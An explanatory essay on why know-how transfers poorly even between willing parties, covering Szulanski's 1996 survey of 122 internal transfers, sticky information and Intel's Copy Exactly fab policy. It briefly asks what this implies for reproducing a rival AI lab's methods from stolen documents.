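# Why documented, willing transfers of know-how still struggle, and what that implies for copying AI methods from leaked documents

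## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

Knowledge transfer is the attempt to take a way of working that succeeds in one place and make it succeed in another. Companies attempt it when they open a second factory or tell a weak branch to copy a strong one. The subject is interesting largely because know-how often transfers poorly even when both sides want the transfer to succeed.

*Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) points out that transfers of know-how within a company could be faster and initially less complicated than transfers between companies, because they face fewer confidentiality and legal obstacles. Yet companies that compare their own units often find large differences in performance. Szulanski, then at the Wharton School, reports gaps of 2 to 1 "rather frequently" between otherwise comparable units, and gaps as wide as 10 to 1. Robert Camp, a specialist at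 Xerox in benchmarking (the systematic comparison of performance), told him that gaps of 200 to 300 percent were typical. These figures come from one researcher's experience and one practitioner's word, so they are best treated as rough estimates. Szulanski calls the evidence for such gaps sparse, though unequivocal.

A gap of 2 to 1 ought to close if the better method is available on request, but large companies have had poor results trying to close such gaps. General Motors had great difficulty moving manufacturing practices between its divisions, and IBM had limited success in spreading redesigned logistics and hardware design processes across its business units. Szulanski's survey of 122 transfers attributed most of the difficulty to causes other than the usual explanation, which was that people did not want to share or did not want to learn.

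### Source, recipient and what passes between them

Suppose a bakery whose rye bread sells well opens a second shop. The first shop is the *source*, the unit that already performs a practice well, and the new shop is the *recipient*, the unit that tries to reproduce it. In Szulanski's usage, a practice is an organisation's routine use of knowledge, and it resides partly in individual skills and partly in how people work together. He prefers "transfer" to "diffusion" because he means a distinct event between two particular parties, where the recipient's identity matters.

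The owner's recipe card, with its weights and oven temperatures, is *codified knowledge*, meaning knowledge that someone has recorded in a manual, recipe, specification, program or paper. *Tacit knowledge* is what people use in their work but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. If the baker always opens the back door while the loaves cool but never thought to mention it, she can add a line to the card. She cannot do the same for how she judges the dough, when she presses it with her thumb and knows that it needs ten more minutes, because she would struggle to say what she felt.

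She may also be wrong about why her bread is good. The crust could come from the flour, the old oven's uneven heat, or both. *Causal ambiguity* is uncertainty, even among those who succeed, about which parts of a practice produce the result and how they interact. Szulanski takes the idea from Lippman and Rumelt, who in 1982 modelled a capability as a production function, a rule that turns inputs into output. They argued that a capability is hard to repeat most likely because it is unclear what the inputs are and how they combine. In the pure case, nobody can determine the reasons for success or failure even afterwards, so nobody can list the inputs unambiguously, much less measure what each one contributes. Szulanski adds that the new site may have peculiarities nobody fully understands, so the second shop can follow the card perfectly and still fail because of its water.

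*Absorptive capacity*, a term from Cohen and Levinthal (1990), is the recipient's ability to recognise, understand and apply new knowledge by building on what it already knows. A trained baker can follow the instruction "prove until doubled", while someone who has never baked needs a teacher to explain it. How much know-how a document conveys therefore depends a good deal on the reader and cannot be judged from the document alone.

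### From Polanyi to sticky information

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who argued in 1958 that a skilled performer follows a "set of rules which are not known as such to the person following them". Von Hippel's *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994) gives the example of swimmers, who stay afloat partly because they never quite empty their lungs when they breathe out, and who are probably unaware of doing it. It adds that medical experts are generally unaware of the rules they follow to reach a diagnosis. Polanyi concluded that if nobody can specify an art in detail, it cannot be taught by prescription, and a learner can acquire it only by example, as an apprentice does from a master. He thought modern industry still depended on such knowledge.

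Economists mostly assumed that know-how transfers easily. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962 that transmitting a body of information frequently costs very little, and that without legal protection any one buyer could reproduce it and so destroy the seller's monopoly. On that view, someone who stole the information could use it about as well as someone who bought it. But in 1969, according to Szulanski's summary, Arrow wrote that the social channels through which technical knowledge travels have inherently limited capacity and are costly to use.

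Arrow's two observations can both be true because reproducing a text is different from enabling someone to act on it. The essay *Knowledge at a Cost* gives the example of an editor who can send an edited article halfway round the world instantly but needs years to teach a young journalist the skills that went into editing it.

Teece (1977, *Technology transfer by multinational firms*) started from Arrow's later suggestion and measured the cost of transfer as the value of the resources companies had to use to move a manufacturing technology successfully from plants in one country to plants in another. Von Hippel reports the results for 26 international projects. Teece counted the cost of transmitting and absorbing "unembodied" knowledge, such as methods of organisation and operation, quality control and manufacturing procedures, but excluded the knowledge embodied in machinery, blueprints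 and technical specifications. Transfer costs averaged 19 percent of total project cost and ranged from 2 to 59 percent.

Because Teece left the blueprints out, his 19 percent is roughly the cost of conveying what the drawings did not. Von Hippel cites the study as one in which both sides cooperated fully. The range matters as much as the average, since transferring this extra know-how cost almost nothing in at least one project and more than half the budget in at least one other. Teece also measured only successful transfers, so his figures don't show how often transfers fail.

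Von Hippel, an innovation scholar at MIT, named the phenomenon *stickiness*. He defined the stickiness of a unit of information, in a given instance, as the incremental expenditure needed to move it to a specified place in a form that a given seeker can use. By this definition, a file has not been transferred until its recipient can use it, and the same file may be sticky for one reader and not for another. Stickiness also rises if the holder chooses to charge for access or if the seeker lacks the right tools or background. Von Hippel defined the term this broadly so that he could study the effects of stickiness whatever its cause.

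Tacit knowledge is only one of several causes of stickiness; von Hippel, in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, calls tacit information a subset of sticky information. Information can also be sticky because there is so much of it. The designers of a new aeroplane cannot know beforehand which information about its use will matter, so they would have to bring an enormous amount of it into the laboratory to foresee every problem the aeroplane might meet in service. Stickiness also depends on the recipient's background. Artists who want to make pictures with fractal mathematics will typically get little help from a program written for mathematicians.

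The sociologist Harry Collins collected a case that is hard to classify. In an interview that von Hippel quotes, a scientist explained why copying a rival's gravity wave detector was so difficult. One could build a near copy, but the critical thing might be how the first builder glued his transducers, and he might forget to mention that his technician always weighted them down with a copy of the journal *Physical Review*. Anyone could have written that down in one sentence, but nobody knew it was worth including.

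Some technical knowledge is easier to transfer. Richard Nelson, an economist on whom von Hippel draws, distinguished specific designs and practices, which are often costly to acquire and learn to use, from a "generic" understanding of how things work. He argued that new generic knowledge costs relatively little to communicate among professionals in a field, wherever it first appears, because they develop systematic ways of describing it. The stickiness of a body of know-how must therefore depend partly on how much of each kind it contains.

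Szulanski kept von Hippel's term, stickiness, but objected to measuring it by cost. Working out how much difficulty added to the cost of a transfer requires knowing what the same transfer would have cost without difficulty, and companies seldom have that baseline. Two problems can also cost the same even though staff settle one by routine and the other draws in senior managers to find a solution. He proposed looking at how much a transfer forces people to improvise. Stickiness in the broad sense covers cost, delay, and problems that need improvised solutions.

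### The argument about theft

The cases so far involve parties who want the transfer to work. The same lesson might seem to apply when the owner of the knowledge does not want it transferred, as when a chipmaker obtains a competitor's process recipes or an AI developer obtains a rival laboratory's internal papers. *The Production, Transfer and Spillover of Technology* (Eden, Levitas and Martinez, 1997), a review of research on multinational companies, makes a version of this argument. It uses the term "provision costs" for what it takes to supply knowledge to another organisation. These costs are near zero for knowledge that is effectively public and can be substantial for tacit knowledge. High provision costs hurt a company that wants to sell its technology but help one that wants to keep it, because an unintended transfer brings outsiders minimal benefit if they can learn the method only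 by doing it.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Even when the source is willing and the method is in writing, recipients often struggle to reproduce a practice.
2. A thief has the documents but not the source's help.
3. The source's help makes a transfer easier, and a thief has no other advantage that makes up for the lack of it.
4. Therefore a thief will struggle more than a willing recipient does.

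The claim that willing recipients struggle needs evidence of both how often they struggle and how badly. Gaps between units are weak evidence, since a gap may persist because nobody attempted a transfer. Teece's figures bear on the claim more directly.

The thief's position in step 2 is a matter of definition for an imagined thief who has only a set of files. In an actual case, someone has to find out what the thief got. The files may be incomplete, or the thief may have hired two of the engineers and so obtained some of the help along with the documents.

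People who use the argument tend not to state step 3, though it is also an empirical claim, and the hardest one to check. There is some reason to believe its first half. If Polanyi was right, part of a skill can be learned only by example, and someone who steals documents has no expert to watch. Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, add a social reason. They describe firms as communities with shared relationships and codes, and argue that new knowledge is difficult to replicate without such a community. The distinction between replication by an owner and imitation by an outsider rests on the same idea.

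The second half of step 3 is easier to challenge. In a transfer inside a company, the recipient is by definition a unit that does the task less well than the source. A thief may instead be a strong competitor with experienced staff and nearly the same equipment, and so have more absorptive capacity than the sister plant whose difficulties are evidence for step 1.

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *Knowledge and Organization*, give a further reason for caution. Researchers who study how knowledge moves within firms tend to call it sticky, while those who study competition call it leaky, and the two groups seldom compare findings. Brown and Duguid argue that the same knowledge can be both, so they reject the explanation that tacit knowledge sticks and explicit knowledge leaks. The graphical user interface developed at Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in California, found little use inside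 Xerox but made money for Apple and later for Microsoft. In semiconductors, ideas stuck in one company led to the founding of another, in a line from Bell Labs through Shockley and Fairchild to Intel.

Their explanation is based on practice, the work that people actually do together. Knowledge moves easily among people who share a practice and sticks where practices differ, as they often do within a company. A technician may have more in common with technicians at a competitor than with her own chief executive. If that is right, the difficulty of transferring knowledge between two units of one firm is a poor guide to the difficulty between two firms that do the same work. However, the examples are not clean cases of theft by document. In the series of moves between firms that led to Intel, the engineers took their tacit knowledge with them, and Brown and Duguid admit that the Xerox story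 is the more anecdotal of their examples.

The conclusion in step 4 is also weaker than it sounds, because it says only that a thief does worse than a willing recipient, not how much worse or whether the thief eventually succeeds. Teece's range gives an idea of how widely the thief's costs could vary. If a thief had to spend twice as much as the recipient, that would be 4 percent of the total cost for the project with the lowest transfer cost, but more than the entire budget for the project with the highest.

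## A survey of 122 transfers inside eight companies

Much of the support for the claim that recipients struggle even when the source is willing comes from Szulanski's 1996 survey. Other works have cited the article more than 10,500 times, according to *Breaking Down Barriers to Knowledge Transfer*, a profile of Szulanski by INSEAD, where he is a professor. His main conclusion was that units of a company fail to learn from each other more because they do not know how than because they do not want to. The data support that conclusion reasonably well for the transfers he studied, but they are weaker evidence about cases where the source cooperates fully and the method is in writing, because both conditions varied in his sample.

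### How the transfers came into the study

Szulanski looked for companies that had strong incentives to transfer best practices, were already trying to do so, and considered it a priority. More than 60 expressed interest and started a feasibility test. Twelve got through the first phase of the survey, and he accepted eight for the second, among them the oil company Chevron, the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente, the computer services company EDS, and Rank Xerox, the European arm of Xerox.

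At Szulanski's request, each company then listed important activities that had moved between peer units. He told the companies to leave out anything one person could do alone, because his theory concerned organisational routines, which need many people to coordinate. He had promised confidentiality and so could not publish the list, but he gives four examples: software development procedures, drawing standards, activity-based costing (a method of assigning overheads to the activities that cause them) and upward appraisal, in which staff assess their managers. None of the four is a manufacturing process, so the survey may be only a loose guide to factories.

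The final sample covered 122 transfers of 38 practices. For each transfer, Szulanski sent one questionnaire to the source, one to the recipient and one to a third party. He got 271 back, a response rate of 61 percent: 110 from sources, 101 from recipients and 60 from third parties. Asking all three was sensible, because a recipient may blame a delay on the source's secrecy while the source blames it on the recipient's slowness.

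### Four stages, five measures of difficulty

Szulanski divided a transfer into four stages. The first stage, *initiation*, covers everything up to the decision to go ahead. In the bakery example, somebody notices that the second shop's rye bread is worse, finds out who bakes better loaves, and asks whether the method would suit the second shop's oven. The second, *implementation*, runs from the decision to the first day of use. The two units exchange people and information, and often adapt the practice to what they expect the recipient to need.

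*Ramp-up* starts on the first day of use. The recipient usually performs badly at first and works through unexpected problems until its results are satisfactory. *Integration* follows, as the practice becomes routine. A recipient can still go back to its old ways at this stage.

Szulanski called the need to improvise during a transfer "eventfulness". It is zero if the organisation already has routines for everything that comes up.

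He asked respondents about typical problems at each stage rather than counting improvised solutions directly. They read statements describing these problems and answered most of them on a five-point scale from "Yes!" to "No!". One statement about ramp-up was that people had left after being trained, so the recipient had to hire replacements quickly and train them on the job. Another was that the recipient's environment differed from the source's, which forced unforeseen changes. The answers gave one stickiness score per stage. A fifth score compared the outcome with expectations, based on whether milestones slipped by more or less than a month, whether costs ran over by more or less than 30 percent, and how satisfied the recipient was.

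### Correlating difficulty with nine possible causes

Szulanski assembled nine barriers from earlier research that might make a transfer sticky, and he built a scale for each. He then had nine possible causes and five measures of difficulty, but an ordinary correlation compares only two quantities. It is 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relation.

Canonical correlation gets round this by collapsing each set of measures into a single score. Call the five difficulty measures *y*₁ to *y*₅ and the nine barriers *x*₁ to *x*₉, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The method forms two weighted sums:

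difficulty score = *a*₁*y*₁ + *a*₂*y*₂ + … + *a*₅*y*₅

barrier score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₉*x*₉

It then finds the weights *a* and *b* that maximize the correlation between the two scores, and this maximum is called the canonical correlation. The weights are much like regression coefficients. If one questionnaire is a standard deviation higher than another on barrier *x*₁ and equal on the other eight, its barrier score is higher by *b*₁. Barriers with large weights contribute most to the correlation with difficulty.

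Szulanski obtained a canonical correlation of 0.87, which means that the two scores share about 75 percent of their variance. This somewhat overstates how much the barriers explain, because the weights are chosen to make the two scores correlate as strongly as possible. The barriers accounted for 45 percent of the variation in the five difficulty measures themselves using this pair of scores, and about 55 percent after adding the further pairs that the method extracts.

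The weights for the nine barriers were as follows.

| Barrier | What the questions covered | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | Skills, technical and managerial competence, a common language, clear roles | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | Whether people know why the practice works; whether manuals exist and are accurate | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | Ease of communication; whether each side seeks or avoids collaboration | 0.33 |
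| Recipient lacks motivation | Whether the recipient saw benefit in 14 activities that a transfer involves | 0.18 |
| Barren organisational context | Whether the company's measures, policies and culture help units learn from each other | 0.10 |
| Unproven knowledge | Whether there was solid proof that the practice helped | 0.09 |
| Source not perceived as reliable | The source's record, resources and suspected hidden agenda | 0.09 |
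| Source lacks motivation | Whether the source saw benefit in 13 activities that a transfer involves | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | Retraining, monitoring and correction of problems | −0.25 |

(The article's text gives 0.54 for absorptive capacity where its figure has 0.53. Nothing depends on the difference.)

Szulanski classed the three largest as knowledge barriers, whereas managers had usually told him the problem was jealousy between divisions, poor incentives, turf protection, or "not invented here" syndrome, the rejection of anything from outside one's own unit. The business strategy scholar Michael Porter had similarly argued in 1985 that a source has little incentive to pass on know-how, particularly if doing so takes up its best people's time. If the survey is right, a company that relies on bonuses alone to spread good practice is treating a minor cause. Szulanski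 suggested improving recipients' ability to learn, building closer relations between units, and working out why a practice succeeds.

The negative weight surprised him. Retentive capacity is the recipient's ability to keep a new practice going, yet recipients that lacked it appeared to have easier transfers. Respondents reported on transfers only four to eight months after the first day of use, too soon for a recipient to have built strong routines around the new practice. He suggested that the scale was therefore partly measuring how firmly the old practice was in place. A unit with good monitoring and regular retraining has more to unlearn. This explanation is plausible, but he thought of it after seeing the result and did not test it separately.

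### How firm the ranking is

Only 87 of the 271 questionnaires entered the main analysis, mostly because the others had missing answers to the outcome questions. The method fitted 14 weights to those 87 observations, so some of the correlation it found may be due to chance. Some of the 87 may also describe the same transfer, so they may not be fully independent. Szulanski checked the result by dropping the outcome measure, which let him use 142 questionnaires. The correlation fell to 0.84, and the top three barriers kept their order. The order of the others changed, and he concluded that the sample might be too small to fix any weights but the three largest. He also noted that canonical correlation has no statistical significance test for individual weights. The top three are therefore fairly secure, but the results give little basis for ranking the recipient's motivation (0.18) above the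 source's (0.05).

A small weight also doesn't necessarily mean a small effect. On the difficulty side, ramp-up received a weight of only 0.07, but ramp-up problems correlated at 0.64 with implementation problems, so ramp-up added little once implementation was in the sum. The same could have happened to motivation. If unmotivated recipients neglect to build up their skills, or if reluctant sources let the relationship deteriorate, then the weights for absorptive capacity and the relationship will include some of motivation's effect.

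A barrier's weight also depends on how much that barrier varied in the sample. In a village where nobody smokes, smoking explains none of the differences in lung disease. Szulanski chose companies that were already trying to transfer best practices and regarded it as a priority, so their units may seldom have had much reason to hold back. Refusal could still be a severe obstacle wherever it occurs, despite the low weight for source motivation. Every transfer on the lists had gone ahead, so the survey cannot show what happens when a source refuses altogether.

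The lists were not a random sample. Szulanski told the companies to prefer transfers that had shown signs of difficulty, which makes transfers in the sample look harder than transfers in general. But he could rarely get hold of transfers that had run into serious trouble or that companies had abandoned, which makes them look easier. INSEAD describes a case that a survey could easily miss. When Szulanski visited Xerox in the 1990s, the company was ready to give up on a blueprint for computer-assisted sales management in its European units. The blueprint linked several practices that nobody had ever tested or used together.

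The absence of failed transfers could distort the ranking as well as the level of difficulty. A transfer that a hostile source ended in its first month would be strong evidence for the managers' view, but it would be missing from the survey. A company might also abandon a transfer because nobody could work out why the practice succeeded, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

The survey's reported results do not show how often willing recipients struggle, or how badly. Szulanski standardised the scores, so they show only how sticky each transfer was relative to the others. He asked about delays and overruns, but he reported correlations rather than the number of transfers that ran late or over budget.

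The survey also relied on opinions collected after the fact, and the same person rated both the difficulty and its causes. Someone who had a difficult transfer may well decide afterwards that the recipient was incompetent. Szulanski acknowledged that a correlational design does not allow strong claims about causes.

Some of the questions on the two sides also ask about nearly the same thing. The measure of difficulty at initiation includes whether the source "could easily explain" its superior results, which is nearly the reverse of causal ambiguity. The measure of difficulty at implementation includes whether the recipient knew what to ask the source, which is close to absorptive capacity. Szulanski tested his scales and found them statistically distinct, but scales can pass such a test and still share some content, so part of the 0.87 probably comes from this overlap.

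Source motivation got the smallest weight of all, even though the initiation scale includes a statement that the source was reluctant to share crucial knowledge. That overlap should have tied difficulty more closely to the source's motivation, so the low weight strengthens his case.

### Manuals and willingness varied across the sample

Causal ambiguity came second, and it is tempting to picture a source that has written everything down and still cannot say why its practice works. The statements behind the score are broader than that. Several do concern understanding: whether people know why a given action has a given result, whether they could explain a failure afterwards, and whether they know how the necessary skills and resources combine. Three others concern documents. They ask whether operating procedures for the practice are available, whether useful manuals are available, and whether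 the existing manuals and procedures describe precisely what people actually do. (The appendix gives the scale six items but prints at least seven statements, so Szulanski may have merged or dropped one or two. Dropping two would still leave at least one about documents.)

A practice without a usable manual therefore scored as more ambiguous than the same practice with one. Some of the 0.34 may simply reflect that undocumented practices are hard to transfer, which would be mild evidence that good documents help.

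It is difficult to say how much of the weight comes from the documents and how much from real ignorance about causes, because answers within the scale tended to move together. The scale's Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.86. Practices with poor manuals were probably also poorly understood, which makes sense because it is hard to write a good manual for something nobody can explain.

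With the statement about accuracy, Szulanski separated whether a manual is correct from whether it exists. A manual may describe how people worked three years ago, or how a manager believes they work.

Cooperation also varied. The scale for the source's motivation consisted of yes-or-no questions about whether the source saw benefit in documenting the practice for transfer, training the recipient's staff, helping with unexpected problems and lending skilled people. It therefore does not measure how much help the source actually gave.

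The scale for an arduous relationship has only three questions. One asks how easy the two units find it to communicate. The other two ask whether the source, and then the recipient, actively seeks collaboration, receives it well without seeking it, prefers to avoid it, or collaborates only when it has no choice. Szulanski called the relationship a knowledge barrier because a recipient gets knowledge through it when needed. That reasoning fits the communication question better than the other two, since a source that collaborates only when it has no choice is, in ordinary language, unwilling. If the relationship were counted as a motivational barrier instead, absorptive capacity would still rank first, at 0.53, but the contrast between knowledge and motivation would be much less clear than Szulanski made it.

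The questionnaire also defined absorptive capacity more broadly than the theory does. The nine statements used to measure it covered technical skill, whether the recipient had a vision of what it wanted from the transfer, and whether it had a clear division of roles for carrying it out. A unit full of experts could therefore score badly if it had not assigned those roles.

Testing the opening premise of the argument about theft with these data would require looking at how difficult the transfers with complete, accurate manuals and eager sources were. Szulanski did not report results for that group. He showed that difficulty was associated with weak recipients, poor understanding or documentation, and strained relations, so well-documented transfers between friendly and competent units may have gone smoothly.

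### What later studies add

Szulanski (2000), in *The Process of Knowledge Transfer*, returned to the four stages and objected that most models treated a transfer within a firm as a single act, more or less free and instantaneous, and treated difficulty as an anomaly rather than as normal. If a transfer is a process, different barriers may matter at different times, and a single ranking like the one from 1996 will average over those differences.

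Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where he then worked, summarised his findings. The recipient's ability to absorb new knowledge was the most important predictor of difficulty during implementation, which agrees with the earlier result. But motivation and the perceived reliability of the source were significant barriers throughout the first three stages. Both had received small weights in 1996, so the later analysis supports the conventional view more than the earlier one did.

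Motivated recipients also sometimes made matters worse during ramp-up, because pride of ownership could lead a unit to dismiss outside help too early or make changes the practice did not need. Szulanski concluded that transfers may have a natural pace. Haste can keep a recipient from carrying the changes through, while a very slow transfer gives existing habits time to become entrenched.

A later paper, *Overcoming Stickiness* (2016), takes a similar view of the timing of help. It distinguishes "front-loading", where initiation relies on the methods that best allow people to exchange tacit knowledge, from "back-loading", where implementation does. It argues that the effect of either on the difficulty of a transfer depends partly on how causally ambiguous the practice is. If so, a visit from the source's engineers might help more before the decision to transfer for one practice and after it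 for another.

In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski found that adapting a practice made cross-border transfers stickier. Like the 1996 study, theirs analysed 122 internal transfers, which suggests that they reused the same sample. If so, their finding isn't independent confirmation.

Meta-analyses, which pool the statistics of many separate studies, give a better check. *Factors of stickiness in transfers of know-how between MNC units* (Montazemi, Pittaway and colleagues, 2012) examined transfers between units of multinational companies. It began with more than 600 studies and ended with 31 data sets covering 10,432 cases. It analysed how much a subsidiary used new know-how from another unit, which is related to stickiness but not the same.

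They estimated the separate contribution of four factors on a standardised scale. The coefficients were 0.23 for absorptive capacity (the recipient's existing ability to understand the know-how), 0.31 for frequent communication between the units, 0.31 for shared goals and values, and 0.25 for trust. Together, the four factors explained 30 percent of the variation. Absorptive capacity and the relationship between units therefore still matter in a far larger body of evidence, but their order is reversed. Absorptive capacity led Szulanski's list by a wide margin, whereas here its coefficient is smaller than those of all three measures of the relationship. The model did not include causal ambiguity.

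Montazemi and colleagues also planned to test motivation, through the pay of managers and staff on each side, but found too few usable studies. The individual results they cite conflict. Gupta and Govindarajan (2000) found that tying managers' pay to performance had no significant effect on transfers. Fey and Furu (2008) reported that source units shared more when their managers' pay depended on the whole company's performance, and Minbaeva (2008) found that recipients took in more know-how when all their employees received performance pay. Szulanski's doubts about incentives may therefore have been too strong.

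Montazemi and colleagues argue that shared goals make a source less reluctant to pass on what it knows, and that personal ties make people want to cooperate. If they are right, a good relationship works partly by increasing motivation, so there is no clear way to say which of the two matters more.

Kowshik, Chew and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge transfer as a dynamic capability*, reviewed 129 quantitative studies in international settings and found 28 that they could pool. Knowledge transfer correlated with organisational learning, absorptive capacity and innovation, but had no significant relationship with cultural or geographical distance. This suggests that an arduous relationship depends more on how two units deal with each other than on the distance or borders between them. The link with absorptive capacity is harder to interpret, because Kowshik and colleagues treat absorptive capacity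 as a result of transfer, whereas Szulanski treated it as a cause of easy transfer. The correlation fits either account, and both may be true, since a unit that has absorbed one practice should be better prepared for the next.

These results may not apply equally outside a single company. Van Wijk, Jansen and Lyles (2008), in *Inter- and Intra-organizational knowledge transfer*, pooled studies of transfers within and between organisations. They found that both the setting and the way researchers measured the variables affected how strongly transfer was related to its causes and consequences. Szulanski's weights describe units that share an owner and would probably differ for two separately owned firms.

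## Intel's Copy Exactly policy

Intel, the American chipmaker, comes close to the case missing from Szulanski's results, an eager source with accurate manuals. It owned both the source and recipient factories, documented its manufacturing processes in detail, and lost a lot of money when a transfer went badly. Even so, its factories struggled in the 1980s to reproduce processes that already worked elsewhere in the company. In the early 1990s, Intel adopted Copy Exactly, a policy under which a new factory copies an existing one down to the bends in the pipes.

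Most of the detail about the policy comes from Intel itself. *Preface* (Chao, 1998) introduces an issue of the company's technology journal devoted to manufacturing. In one article in that issue, an engineer who had helped start up Intel's Irish factory describes the policy's history, rules and results.

### Why yield exposes a bad copy

A semiconductor factory, or *fab*, makes many chips at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. Its *process* is the sequence of hundreds of steps that turns a blank wafer into working chips. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch part of it away, heat and rinse the wafer, then start on the next layer. A *recipe* holds a machine's settings for one step, such as gas flow, pressure and temperature. The steps interact because each acts on what the earlier ones left behind. By the 1990s, a single metal layer was a stack of several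 materials, and stress between two of them could affect the finished chip.

*Yield*, the share of chips that work, depends on all these steps together. Suppose a process has 400 steps, each of which independently ruins one chip in 1,000. The yield is then 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67 percent. If each step at a second fab ruins two chips in 1,000, the yield there is 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or about 45 percent. An engineer who checked a few hundred chips after any one step would probably notice nothing wrong, yet the second fab would have a third fewer chips to sell. Engineers can tell from a low yield that something in the copy is wrong, but not which step is at fault, and interactions between steps make the fault harder to find.

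The search is also expensive. Eugene Meieran, a senior Intel engineer, wrote in the issue Chao introduced that a high-volume fab cost several billion dollars, so a few months of poor yield waste a large investment.

### Factories that learned the same lessons separately

In the same issue, Mike Splinter, who ran Intel's technology and manufacturing group, described what staff called the "Intel U". Yield dropped predictably whenever a new technology moved from development to manufacturing, then recovered, so the graph made a U. TechInsights' *Craig Barrett* summarises an interview in which Barrett, later Intel's chairman, recalled another name for the trouble, "refsnart", which is "transfer" spelled backwards.

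Barrett had been in charge of manufacturing. In a talk transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), he said that six plants ran nominally the same technology with different equipment, processes and recipes. He said each manager had absolute rule over their plant, and moving a product between plants was "next to impossible".

The 1998 article traces the problem through successive generations of technology, which the industry named after the approximate size of a chip's smallest features in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). At 1.5 microns, a small group of experts managed each transfer with few rules. The receiving factory had to prove the quality of its products again anyway, so it often made improvements at the same time, such as buying the latest machines, choosing a new supplier or switching to a different wafer size. Processes were still simple enough for engineers to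 find the cause when something went wrong.

For its 1.0-micron process, Intel introduced a more formal method in which engineers measured each step to check that it hit a target or stayed within specified limits. In practice, most projects concentrated on matching the finished devices, and factories could still make changes as long as the devices matched.

The first production factory was brand new, and its yields roughly matched those of the development line. Near the end of the second year the two diverged, because the development line focused on yield and the factory on volume. The second and third factories already made other products, and they altered the new process and its equipment to suit their existing methods. Task forces needed several months to catch up, and by then the first factory had moved further ahead. In effect, each factory went through the same learning curve on its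 own.

The 0.8-micron generation went no better. A reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and it took about a year for yields to match.

The engineers were allowed to depart from the written process and did, so this is not a history of people trying to follow it and failing. The brand-new factory, which had no older methods to fit the process around, began well. But a factory could match every number anyone had thought to specify and still lose yield.

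Intel's examples are ordinary physical details. As features shrank, barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water began to affect results, as did the way technicians carried out preventive maintenance. In one case, the length of an electrode's cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. Like the journal in Collins's story of the gravity wave detector, the hose was easy to describe, but apparently nobody had thought to mention it.

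Hatch and Mowery argue in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) that yields rise because engineers deliberately work to improve them. Some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the site where they develop it, so a transfer effectively loses that knowledge. If they are right, a company can reduce the loss by making the second site as similar as possible to the first.

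### The method, step by step

Intel developed Copy Exactly for the 0.5-micron generation. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process or the way people ran it. They could make an exception only if copying was physically impossible, as with the different supply voltage and frequency in Europe, or if a change brought an overwhelming competitive benefit.

The word "might" made the rule demanding. An engineer could reasonably argue that a vacuum pump with fewer bends in its pipe was acceptable as long as the pressure came out the same. Intel prepared a list of answers to such arguments, and it rejected this one. The two pipe layouts might perform the same under ideal conditions, but only an identical layout could guarantee the same behaviour as pressure rose and fell, parts aged and the surroundings changed.

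Copy Exactly is a practical response to causal ambiguity. Someone who does not know which features of a process produce its results has to copy features that may be irrelevant. Barrett said that Intel's factories even had the same paint and floor tiles. The 1998 article, by contrast, warned against spending time and money on matching things that had no effect on the process. That advice is good but hard to follow, because even a detail such as a hose can turn out to affect the results.

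Engineers then compared the new line with the development line at four levels:

1. **Physical inputs.** These are the energy and materials that reach the wafer, such as gas flows, temperatures, pressures and radio-frequency power. Engineers copied the settings and whatever might influence them, including pipe diameters, software and versions of circuit boards, and then measured the inputs at both sites.
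2. **Results of each step.** They compared properties such as the thickness, electrical resistance and composition of a film.
3. **Test structures.** These are simple devices, such as capacitors and winding metal lines, that show whether a group of steps works together.
4. **The finished product.** They measured the characteristics of the actual chips.

The new line had to pass formal statistical tests at each level before engineers moved on to the next. If it failed, they had to find and remove the cause, going back to the previous level's inputs if necessary.

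Engineers were not to compensate for one error by changing another setting. If a film came out too thick because the chamber was slightly too hot, an engineer could shorten the step until the film passed the thickness test, but that would hide the temperature error. The film would still have formed at the wrong temperature, and for a different length of time, so it might differ in some property that nobody measured, such as how well it stuck to the next layer.

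A new factory also has to copy a moving target, because the development line keeps improving the process during the transfer. Intel therefore began controlling changes before the transfer started. Each change went into the development and production lines within one week, or on an approved schedule. An engineer at the new factory could propose an improvement, but all the sites had to adopt it together. Suppliers had to introduce their improvements on the development line first. In the MIT thesis *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces*, Fong follows one proposal through this system and says that little had been written about how Intel maintained a process after transferring it.

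The first machine of each type at the new site counted as a change too. Staff audited it and listed every difference from the original on an "equipment difference form", with the risk each difference posed and the plan to correct it. Managers then reviewed the form. Engineers from development and production jointly audited both lines during the transfer and for some time afterwards. Both sites trained their staff and ran their machines from the same documents. Intel stressed that these were not copies, which presumably kept the two sites' instructions from diverging.

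For the 0.35- and 0.25-micron generations, Intel extended the policy to nearly every aspect of its fabs. Plant managers from all the sites set the direction together, and joint teams of engineers worked out the details for each part of the process.

### What happened to the yields

At the 0.5-micron generation, two new factories started with the same yields as the development line, and all three lines then improved together. By the 0.25-micron generation, Intel said, new factories routinely matched the original from their first test wafer and began volume production immediately. Splinter declared the Intel U "non-existent". Gray (2001), in *Application of the Copy Exact Methodology to Systems Implementation*, reports that the time from qualifying a new fab's machines to making a profit fell from 24 months to 13.

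Copy Exactly helped engineers trace a subtle fault in the metal lines of chips made on Intel's 0.5 micron process. Because they had copied nearly everything, they only had to check the list of permitted exceptions and audit the production line for copying errors. That left two possible causes, and a simple experiment on test wafers showed within a week that someone had mistyped a recipe. Intel thought the search would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

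The saving is plausible, because each extra difference between two production lines adds to what engineers may have to test. If two differences might be causing a problem, testing every combination of the original line's settings and the copy's takes four runs. With ten differences it takes 1,024, although engineers can use far fewer in a well-designed experiment.

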